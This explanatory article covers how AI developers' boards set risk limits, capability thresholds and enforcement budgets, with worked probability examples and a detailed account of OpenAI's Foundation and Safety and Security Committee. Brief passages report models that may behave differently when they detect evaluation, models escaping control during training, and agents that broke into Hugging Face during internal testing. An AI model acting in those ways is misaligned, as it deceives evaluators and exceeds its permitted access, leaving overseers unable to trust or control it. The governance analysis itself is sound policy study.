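# Corporate governance of AI developers: board risk limits, non-negotiable safety requirements and the funding of enforcement

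## Boards, risk limits and safety budgets: the background

Corporate governance is the set of rules, offices and procedures that determine who makes a company's decisions and who is accountable for them. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, those decisions include how much risk of severe harm to accept, which safety requirements nobody may waive, and how much to spend on enforcing them. The law sets only loose limits on these decisions, so the companies' directors and executives make most of them.

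### What a board does

A board of directors is a small group, often about ten people, with final authority over a company. Shareholders normally elect them. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the strategy and the largest financial commitments, and oversees how the company handles risk. Management, meaning the chief executive and the executives below, runs the company day to day. It trains the models, hires staff, sets prices and proposes launch dates. Most directors work elsewhere and meet a handful of times a year, so they depend heavily on what management shows them. The two groups also overlap. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

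Directors of an ordinary corporation owe it a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the company's best interests. Under that duty, harm to outsiders matters mainly when it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers for the company. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, they must balance investors' interests against those of the people affected by the company's conduct and against a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic, one of the developers with this legal form, told investors that its directors are protected from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. No law requires an independent audit of whether such a company keeps to its purpose. A public benefit corporation's board may therefore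 turn down a profitable release to protect outsiders, but it will seldom be required to do so.

### The main developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, operates through a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace. It is not listed on a stock market and has postponed its planned debut to the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation whose shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the ticker ANT, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut* confirms. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, merged with the rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026)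 reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Its parent is a Texas corporation, according to SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), and went public in June. Alphabet, which owns Google, the maker of the Gemini models, is a conventional listed corporation, as are Microsoft and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft develops its own models and held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group when that company took its present form in October 2025.

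News reports described Anthropic as the first major model developer to list, which is true among companies that do little else, though investors could already buy a share of xAI by buying SpaceX. Outside shareholders in a listed company usually have some influence over the board because they can vote directors out. Anthropic's outside shareholders can't do this because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

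### Who gains from a release and who bears the harm

Suppose a company has finished a model that might help someone with no training in computer security carry out a cyberattack. In this invented example, releasing the model would bring in $300 million of profit a year. It would also create a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that costs hospitals, banks and their customers $50 billion, an expected loss of $500 million a year. If the courts would make the company pay a tenth of the damage, its expected bill is $50 million a year. The company's expected gain from the release is then $250 million a year and outsiders' expected loss is $450 million, so together they are $200 million worse off. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. This total leaves out whatever customers gain from the model beyond the price they pay. A large enough gain would make the total positive,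 but the company would still collect the profit while outsiders bore most of the risk.

A tenth may be too high, since investigators may struggle to trace an attack to one model, and the company can argue in its defence that the attacker is guilty. Recovery is also limited because shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If a company with $20 billion of assets causes $50 billion of damage, it cannot pay the last $30 billion, and its owners don't have to. Lawsuits and lost reputation discipline companies tolerably well over small, frequent failures, but they work worst for rare and very large ones.

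The executives closest to the release are badly placed to correct for this. They answer for revenue and often hold a lot of company stock. They can see the cost of a delay this quarter, but an attack that never happened does not appear in the accounts. The board is the body that can overrule the chief executive. An accident on this scale could also end the company, so preventing one falls within the directors' duty even on the narrowest reading. Directors may own shares too, so it matters who appoints them and what they are allowed to consider.

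Anthropic acknowledges the conflict in its prospectus, the document that a company gives investors before it sells them shares. It warns that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies do not develop and deploy it responsibly, as the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) noted. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* called the warning extraordinary for a company that means to profit from the technology, and counted about 80 of 261 main pages on risks in an earlier draft, against about 38 of 277 in SpaceX's prospectus. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained instead that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. In either case, the warning protects the company against investors who might later claim that nobody told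 them about the risk, but it does not limit how much risk the board will take. Investors who read it can also decline to buy the shares, while the hospital in the example has no such choice.

### Risk appetite, thresholds and residual risk

Setting such a ceiling takes several steps, each with its own term. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a board is willing to take to pursue the company's aims. For the cyber model, the board might decide to sell tools to programmers and security teams and to accept some petty fraud by customers, but not a real increase in the chance of an attack that closes hospitals. Risk tolerance is the stated limit, in numbers or words, beyond which the company does not accept a particular risk. The board might write that the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack with the model's help must stay below 1 in 10,000.

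No laboratory can directly measure a chance of 1 in 10,000, but engineers can measure how a model performs in a test. Developers therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safeguards. One threshold for the cyber model might be the ability, with its refusals switched off, to guide people without security training through a complete break-in to a realistic practice network. The safeguards could include training the model to refuse, software that scans conversations for signs of attack planning, and identity checks on customers who want the strongest tools. A developer sets out its capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires in a safety framework, its published policy on severe risks.

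Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Without them, the model carried a 1 in 100 chance of a severe attack each year. If they stop 95 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000, which is still five times the board's limit. To meet that limit, the safeguards would have to stop 99 of every 100. So a company can follow its safety framework fully, detecting the dangerous ability and switching on every listed safeguard, and still run more risk than its board meant to accept. If a company publishes a framework without stating a risk tolerance, nobody inside or outside the company can tell whether the safeguards are enough.

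Petro (2025), in *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews*, an article for the magazine of an American association of company directors, argues that boards need to define their appetite for AI risk explicitly. The examples come from health care, where decisions about an AI system's accuracy look technical but are governance choices, with consequences for the people affected, for costs and for reputation. An engineer who settles for 95% accuracy instead of 99% has decided how much risk the hospitals will carry, whether or not a director knows about it.

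### What makes a requirement non-negotiable

A non-negotiable requirement is a safety condition that nobody with a commercial interest in the decision can waive for a given model or deal. Writing "must" in a company policy does little by itself to make a requirement non-negotiable. For example, a company might have a rule that it will not release its cyber model until expert testers have spent 500 hours trying, and failing, to get the model's help with a complete attack. Five tests determine whether this rule is non-negotiable.

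1. The company fixes it in advance. The board adopts the rule before anyone knows the model's results or the price of a delay.
2. People can measure whether the model meets it. Two reviewers with the same evidence would agree about 500 hours of failed attempts; they might well disagree about "adequate safeguards".
3. Those who profit cannot waive it. No exception is open to the head of product, to a chief executive with a large shareholding or to an important customer.
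4. Changing it takes a separate and visible procedure. The company may revise the rule, since testing methods go out of date, but it does so by a recorded and published decision, apart from any pending launch.
5. Someone outside the project checks it. The checker does not report to the people whose launch depends on the answer, and preferably does not work for the company at all.

A rule can meet a standard on paper, such as being measurable, but fail it in practice. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic conceded in its draft prospectus that models may notice when the company is evaluating them, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. A model that recognised the testers might refuse their requests for 500 hours and then behave differently with a customer. The 500-hour figure would be exact, but it would measure how the model behaves with testers rather than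 with customers.

OpenAI's charter has a provision that comes close to barring people from waiving safety requirements when they stand to profit. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. However, outsiders can't easily observe directors' reasons, and a director who favours a launch can usually describe it as good for the mission.

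There are serious arguments against binding rules of this kind. The cyber model would also help defenders find and repair flaws in their own systems, and a rule from last year could keep it from them because of an obsolete test. If a rival is about to release something similar, a delay costs the company sales and protects hardly anyone. This is the reasoning behind the competitor clause, which relaxes a safety requirement if rivals proceed without it. Defenders of binding rules can accept all this but reply that the people who raise these arguments just before a launch have the most to gain from it, and that some rival will nearly always be close behind. The two sides disagree about whether they expect worse errors from a rule written without knowledge of the case or from executives' judgement under commercial pressure. A separate amendment procedure is a compromise. It lets the company correct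 a bad rule, but the change must be made openly and outside the meeting that decides the launch.

### Enforcement, safety research and growth

Rules also cost money to apply. Enforcement spending is the money, computing power and staff that a company uses to test, monitor, secure, audit and, where needed, stop AI systems. For the cyber model, it covers the 500 hours of expert testing, the computers that scan live conversations, protection for the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy), an outside auditor, and someone on duty at night with the authority to cut off an account. Growth investment is spending on more capable models, data centres, products and sales.

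Safety research is separate from enforcement. Researchers look for methods that do not exist yet, such as reliable ways to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is deceiving its users, and most of their work has no bearing on whether a particular model is released next week. Enforcement staff apply existing methods to that model and can hold back its release. A company could double its research budget and still have nobody reading the alerts from its monitoring system. It could also enforce strictly without doing any research, by using techniques that others have published. Some work involves both. For example, engineers who build a better detector of attack planning are doing research until the detector is put into use, and enforcement after that.

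Published figures often don't separate the two. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times. "Safety work" could mean either kind. The percentage also covers only research computing, so it doesn't measure what the company spends on security staff, auditors or monitoring customers' traffic. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety, but it gave no amount for safety. Figures for growth spending are easier to find. The Tech Portal puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That sum is not purely growth investment, because safety tests and monitoring also need computing power.

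## Risk management theory: from a board's risk limit to a release decision

A board that has set a risk tolerance still has to turn it into criteria engineers can test before a launch. Nuclear power and aviation have had procedures for this for decades, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to AI developers. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. They found it striking that developers' own safety frameworks hardly referred to this older practice and did not start, as it does, by defining a limit on risk.

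### From the limit to the decision

The procedure starts with the risk tolerance, which Campos and colleagues want a developer to state as a probability and a severity over a period of time. If nobody can sensibly quantify the severity, they accept a description of the harmful event with a probability attached. Their example is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, though a real board would presumably pick a much lower figure. They compare the tolerance to a budget. A developer that wants its model to excel at programming may allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks, which leaves less for other risks.

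To estimate how much of the risk budget a model would use, the developer maps the paths from the model to the harm. Engineers in other industries do this with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a criminal group getting hold of a capable model, and follows the possible consequences forward. A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Both methods break the paths into steps small enough to estimate.

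Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) worked this stage out in more detail in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They multiply how often someone attempts the path by the probability that every step succeeds and by the harm if every step does. They estimate these quantities first for attackers without AI and then for attackers with it, and the difference is the model's contribution. Data are often missing, so they ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts discuss and revise their answers before the researchers combine them. One risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. As a check, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, in a field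 with unusually good records of past attacks.

No map of this kind is complete. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Campos and colleagues therefore add open-ended red teaming, in which testers, some from outside the company, look for dangers missing from the map.

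The next stage turns the map into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, usually the model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Each pair forms a rule that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another. In the framework's fictional example, a model that solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs protection at a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A developer that sets any two of the risk tolerance, the level of capability and the strength of the safeguards also determines the third. Since few safeguards exist against the worst harms, developers can often adjust only the capability.

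Some control indicators measure how hard it would be to steal the model, and others measure how often users get round its refusals. For the most capable models, Campos and colleagues also ask for positive evidence that a model able to do great harm will not do it. They noted that as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a method that could strongly guarantee this.

Under this rule, the developer may go ahead only if its safeguards reach the required level, and it pauses development until they do. The framework covers training as well as release, because a model could escape its developers' control before any customer has used it. The developer therefore tests the model repeatedly during training and after launch, to find the most it could do rather than its typical performance. Most of the preparation should come before the final training run, because security takes a long time to build and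 the team should set its limits before it is under pressure to meet a release date.

### Who decides and who checks

Campos and colleagues divide this work among people with different interests. A risk owner is a senior manager who is personally accountable for one risk, such as the misuse of a model to make biological weapons, and makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges those decisions but owns no risk, because people can't independently challenge their own decisions. The board oversees senior management, usually through a risk or audit committee, and is responsible for looking further ahead than the next launch. Internal auditors check whether the procedure and the safeguards work in practice. They may investigate any part of the company, and they report to the board's audit committee instead of to the managers they examine. Outside auditors supply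 technical knowledge that the internal auditors lack.

This separation helps because managers at each level of a company have reasons to pass on good news and hold back bad news, and senior management may hear only a small fraction of what staff know about a risk. A board that relies on the risk owner alone would learn that the safeguards had passed the test but might not learn that the team had tried three versions of it.

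### Three ways to state a limit

Everything above depends on the limit being stated as a probability, and most developers have not written theirs that way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the alternatives. Its term "risk threshold" means the same as "risk tolerance".

The most direct way to state a risk limit is as the probability of a given harm, because this concerns what happens to people rather than what a model can do. It also lets a board treat different dangers consistently, by counting deaths or dollars from a cyberattack and an epidemic in the same units. If the board fixes the limit in advance, it is harder to decide after seeing the estimate that the risk was acceptable all along. But the limit also gives people who want to launch a reason to push the estimate down, and they can use its uncertainty to do so with what Koessler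 and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility".

A capability threshold is easier to check than a risk limit, but it is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. The resulting thresholds can be too strict or too loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one published framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework said only "severe harm".

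The remaining option is to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is already present. Criminals attacked computer networks long before language models existed, so it makes sense to count only the risk the model adds. For a danger that did not exist before, such as a model acting outside human control, there is nothing to compare with. Koessler and colleagues insist on measuring absolute increases, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks kills far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Choosing the baseline is harder. It could be the world without any AI, with the company's own earlier models, or with its competitors' models too, and the same release can look reckless against one of these and harmless against another.

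Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company define a risk tolerance, use it to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when it decides about a particular model. If a risk estimate still exceeds the tolerance, that could trigger further testing by outsiders or a notice to the board or a regulator, which might have a right of veto. They would let risk estimates determine decisions only once the estimates become more reliable.

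### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in other industries have used figures of this kind for decades. The table gives some that Koessler and colleagues collected.

| Activity and harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation: a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
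| Dutch nuclear power: an accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch nuclear power: an accident that kills 100 people | 1 in 10 million per year |
| Dutch nuclear power: an accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year |

The aviation figure corresponds to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. It limits the risk per flight hour but not the total number of failures. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year exactly at the limit would have one such failure every ten years on average.

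The Dutch rule limits the probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 1 in 100,000 divided by N². An accident ten times as deadly must therefore be a hundred times as rare, although making it ten times as rare would be enough to keep the expected number of deaths the same. The regulator has chosen to be especially averse to large accidents, which matters for AI because most of the feared events are large.

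Between the two British figures, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find the phrase vague, but unlike a single figure, it requires an operator already below the absolute limit to keep reducing the risk where practicable.

Few regulators have based these limits on a systematic analysis of costs and benefits. Many use the same limit for the death of an individual, 1 in a million per year, and Koessler and colleagues suspect that they largely copied one another. Others looked at the risks people accept when they drive, or compared nuclear power with coal. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability varies between industries and countries from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, so an AI company has no standard figure to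 borrow. AI might need its own cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, but some of the largest, such as scientific discoveries, may never show up in anyone's revenue.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a board decides to accept one severe biological event every 40,000 years, or 0.000025 a year, that would not have happened without its model. It defines a severe event as a deliberate release that kills at least 1,000 people. The board's limit is 25,000 times the Dutch nuclear limit for the same number of deaths. The UK's limits for the transport of dangerous substances are less strict than the Dutch limit. They treat 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable, and the board's figure falls between the two.

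The company's experts estimate that someone makes a serious attempt at such an attack once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. They also judge that the model, with its safeguards off, would be decisive in 5% of attempts, meaning that the attacker would succeed with its help and fail without it. Without safeguards, the model would therefore cause 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 events a year, or one in 200 years. The safeguards have to bring 0.005 down to 0.000025. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of cases in which they may fail:

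0.000025 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.005, or 0.5%.

If there is one serious attempt every year instead of one every ten, the same calculation gives 0.05%.

The company can also do this calculation in reverse to set a capability threshold. Suppose its engineers can't get the failure rate below 2%. With 0.1 attempts a year, the model may be decisive in at most 0.000025 ÷ (0.1 × 0.02) = 1.25% of attempts. The experts would have to say what test score corresponds to 1.25%. That score becomes the threshold, and the company can't release a model that exceeds it with its present safeguards.

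Now suppose the engineers reduce the failure rate in tests to 0.3%. With 0.1 attempts a year, the residual risk is one event in about 67,000 years, and the release is within the limit. With one attempt a year, it is one in about 6,700 years, six times the limit. The decision depends on how often people try to commit mass murder with a pathogen, which no test of the model can measure. The risk owner should not choose between 0.1 and 1, because their own launch depends on the choice. Under the framework, the chief risk officer challenges the figure and the auditors check where it came from.

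The failure rate is also difficult to establish. If the safeguards stop all of 600 independent, realistic test attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that they fail less than 0.5% of the time. To show a rate below 0.05% with the same confidence, it needs about 6,000 tests without a failure. Each test attack must be a whole campaign by a determined person, not a single question. If each question had an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who asked a hundred times would have a 39% chance of getting at least one answer. A company that tested single questions and reported the result as the failure rate for campaigns would therefore exceed its risk limit by a wide margin.

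### Whether anyone can estimate these probabilities

The main objection to this method is that its inputs are guesses, so the result of dividing one by the product of two others is also a guess. There have been few biological attacks to count. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported experts' view that even AI's effect on biological capability is hard to quantify, because biological data are uncertain and much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice and hard to write down.

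*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a real counterpart to the invented example. It estimates the yearly probability that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. In its scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. Without safeguards, the central estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, equivalent to about 12,000 additional expected deaths. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert estimate for human-caused epidemics of any kind rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, given certain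 AI capabilities.

Experts can produce such numbers, and their central estimates are fairly close together. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they draw on the same limited evidence and could all be wrong in the same direction. The ranges are also very wide, with Righetti's 90% interval for the probability with AI running from 0.15% to 13%. Under the invented board's limit, the central estimates would allow safeguards to fail in about 0.3% of cases, but that figure is a poor engineering specification because one of its inputs could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

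Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, to show that a calculated probability depends on the argument behind it being sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation is a poor guide to the actual risk. In the worked example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the case for the safeguards is mistaken and they stop nothing. The expected risk is then 0.99 × 0.000025 + 0.01 × 0.005, or about 0.000075 a year. That is three times the limit, and most of it comes from the possibility of error. To claim a risk of one event in 40,000 years, the company must be more than 99% sure of its own reasoning, which is hard to justify in a field this young.

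The usual alternative is to drop the probabilities and rely on a capability threshold. Suppose the board decides that if the model can guide a biology graduate through the critical laboratory work, the company will release it only with safeguards that stop 95% of expert attacks. This rule contains no probability of harm, and two testers could agree on whether a model meets it. But if there are 0.1 attempts a year and the model plays a decisive role in 5% of them, the rule permits one severe event in 4,000 years. With one attempt a year, it permits one in 400. A director who thinks 95% is enough must either believe that attempts are very rare or accept far more risk than the original limit allowed. The capability threshold still depends on the same judgement about attackers and acceptable harm, but nobody can dispute that judgement because nobody has written it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023)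 illustrates the general point with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that when a decision can't be avoided, imprecise and contested expert probabilities are all there is to work with, and that doing nothing must be assessed as one of the options.

This reply refutes the idea that capability thresholds avoid guesswork, but it doesn't show that the guesses are good enough to decide a release. A written formula can make matters worse, because a manager with a stake in the result can see exactly which inputs to adjust. If the risk owner halves both the estimated number of attempts and the share in which the model is decisive, the permitted failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, and no one could prove either change wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps, so that no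 one person controls the result. Murray and colleagues add that numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong. A forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is clearly mistaken if damage stays flat, whereas a forecast of "significant" damage fits almost any outcome. This check works for cybercrime, where losses occur every year, but it will not help much with an event that the board expects once in 40,000 years.

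Some critics object more to who sets numerical risk limits than to the use of numbers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites nuclear energy as the precedent for setting limits. It argues that because society has never agreed on a tolerance for AI risk, developers can apply the vocabulary of safety engineering to speculative or unverifiable thresholds. On this view, publishing a figure of 1 in 40,000 without an accepted process behind it would gain a company little besides respectability.

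The case for using probabilities is therefore strongest when a board is writing its rules and weakest on the day of a launch. To do the calculation, directors have to state how many attacks they expect, and the result can reveal that a safeguard that sounds strong is ten times too weak. But a launch rule has to lead different evaluators to the same verdict, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also proposes. Test scores and failure rates can come close to meeting this standard, unlike estimates of how many people will attempt mass murder next year.

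### Several developers, each within its own limit

Suppose five developers have comparable models and each adopts the invented board's limit. Each has safeguards that fail in 0.5% of cases, so each on its own allows one severe event in 40,000 years. But an attacker whom one model refuses can try the next. If the safeguards fail independently, someone who tries all five has about a 2.5% chance of getting through at least one, and the combined risk is one event in about 8,000 years. The combined risk would be lower if all the safeguards had the same weaknesses, since an attacker who failed against one would then fail against the rest. It would be higher if the wider availability of capable models encouraged more people to try. It also grows with the number of dangers. Five companies that each apply the limit separately to four kinds of catastrophe could together allow one catastrophe in 2,000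 years, although no board has approved a risk above one in 40,000 years for any one kind.

Limits based on marginal risk make this accumulation harder to see. If each developer may add 0.000025 a year to a baseline that includes every model already on the market, the fifth release passes as easily as the first while the total risk keeps rising. A company might even argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's model already offers the same help. Once all five models are on sale, every company can make this argument, yet the risk would fall if they all withdrew their models. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected systems in the baseline could lead every company to behave recklessly because it assumes that the others will. The competitor clause rests on the same reasoning.

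Regulators in other industries have dealt with accumulation by limiting the total risk. The American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They now allow 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same overall, and the operator has to add up the risks. For AI, the total would have to cover several companies as well as several dangers. If society accepted one severe biological event in 40,000 years from all five developers together, an equal share for each would be one in 200,000 years, and the permitted failure rate in the worked example would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%.

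Equal shares would not satisfy everyone, because a company with ten times as many users would ask for more and a newcomer would need a share that another company had to give up. No board can settle this for its competitors. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and say that in principle regulators should set it through a democratic process. Koessler and colleagues also prefer regulators, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on outsiders. Unless a regulator divides the total among companies, a board that sets its own limit can only guess how many other companies to allow for.

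## Charters and filings: who can set the limit and who can overrule it

Until a regulator sets a limit for all developers together, each company's directors decide how much risk to accept. How firmly that decision holds depends on who appoints the directors, who can stop a particular model, and who can change the rules on both. OpenAI and Anthropic have built unusual structures to keep these powers away from ordinary investors. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the founders hold most of the votes.

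### OpenAI: the Foundation and the company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business under it. When it proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's oversight, the attorney general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, began a review in October 2024. That office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The attorney general of California, who supervises charitable assets held in the state, also reviewed the plan. OpenAI dropped its original proposal, and in October 2025 both offices agreed not to oppose a different one. Their conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General.

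The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The memorandum uses "sole" only for appointments, so someone else may also be able to remove directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, sell material assets, or create new shares that vote for directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give it up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which gives the state time to go to court but not a veto.

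Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners a year after the deal. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. If the Foundation's directors wanted to overrule the company's, most of them would be reviewing their own decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, pointed out that two of the newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to appear on its website.

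The conditions partly answer this objection. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, so a person who sits on both boards should apply the same test on each. California also requires these directors to take yearly training on their duties to each board, and the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. But directors who have spent a year approving a growth plan may find it hard to set that plan aside when a safety question arises, whatever the charter requires.

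### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is meant to provide independent judgement. When OpenAI (2024) set it up, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four members. In September 2024 the board gave it its own authority, and Altman left the committee. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

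Under the 2025 conditions, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. Kolter, the chair, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. He and the attorney general are the only people named in the California memorandum, according to Fortune (2025).

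The committee can require the company to add safeguards, and it can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. If the committee finds the residual risk too high, it can stop the release without proving that anyone broke a rule.

The memorandum lets the committee be stricter than the thresholds require, but nothing in it stops the committee from accepting a release that exceeds them. The committee can therefore veto management's decisions, but no fixed limit binds the committee itself. If its members became convinced that a rival was about to release something worse, they could let the model through.

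The reach of the veto is also unclear. The company and the Foundation agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for not explaining what counts as "safety and security". The release of a model clearly counts. The committee also oversees model development practices, but the power to halt that the memorandum explicitly gives it applies to releases. A dangerous model can do damage before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier failures to contain those agents.

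There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that there had been no pushback. This is better evidence than a charter because it concerns actual decisions. But management has little reason to resist a delay of a few days, and outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or for how long, so they can't tell whether a delay has ever seriously hurt OpenAI.

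OpenAI's later description of the process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), doesn't make clear whether every high-risk release reaches the committee or only those that management chooses to send. It says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. The company's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee.

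The committee's members are part-time directors, so the committee also depends heavily on its staff. The California memorandum obliges the company to provide the Foundation with the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two about what is reasonable. On paper this is a strong way to fund enforcement, because the committee could ask for a team of engineers and, with the Foundation board's support, the company would have to supply them. Yet *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Engineers lent by the company would also have to return to it afterwards, which might affect how hard they pressed their former managers.

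### What the attorneys general can enforce

Without the two states' involvement, the Foundation's board could weaken most of these arrangements on its own. It must now tell both attorneys general in advance about important changes. California must be notified of any material change in the committee's authority, and it receives the contract that grants the approval right. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes.

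Senior people from the company must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Most of its directors must be independent, though the company's board decides which directors count as independent.

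The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. The memorandum gives it no right to charge OpenAI for experts who examine a model or the committee's work. The guaranteed funding therefore protects the ownership structure better than the safety decisions that structure is meant to improve.

Not For Private Gain, a critic of the deal, said in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claimed "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Both could be right, because OpenAI's competitors offer so little mission-focused governance.

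California sued OpenAI in November 2026 despite the memorandum. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contractual rights would survive a planned stock market listing.

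### Paul Christiano's appointment

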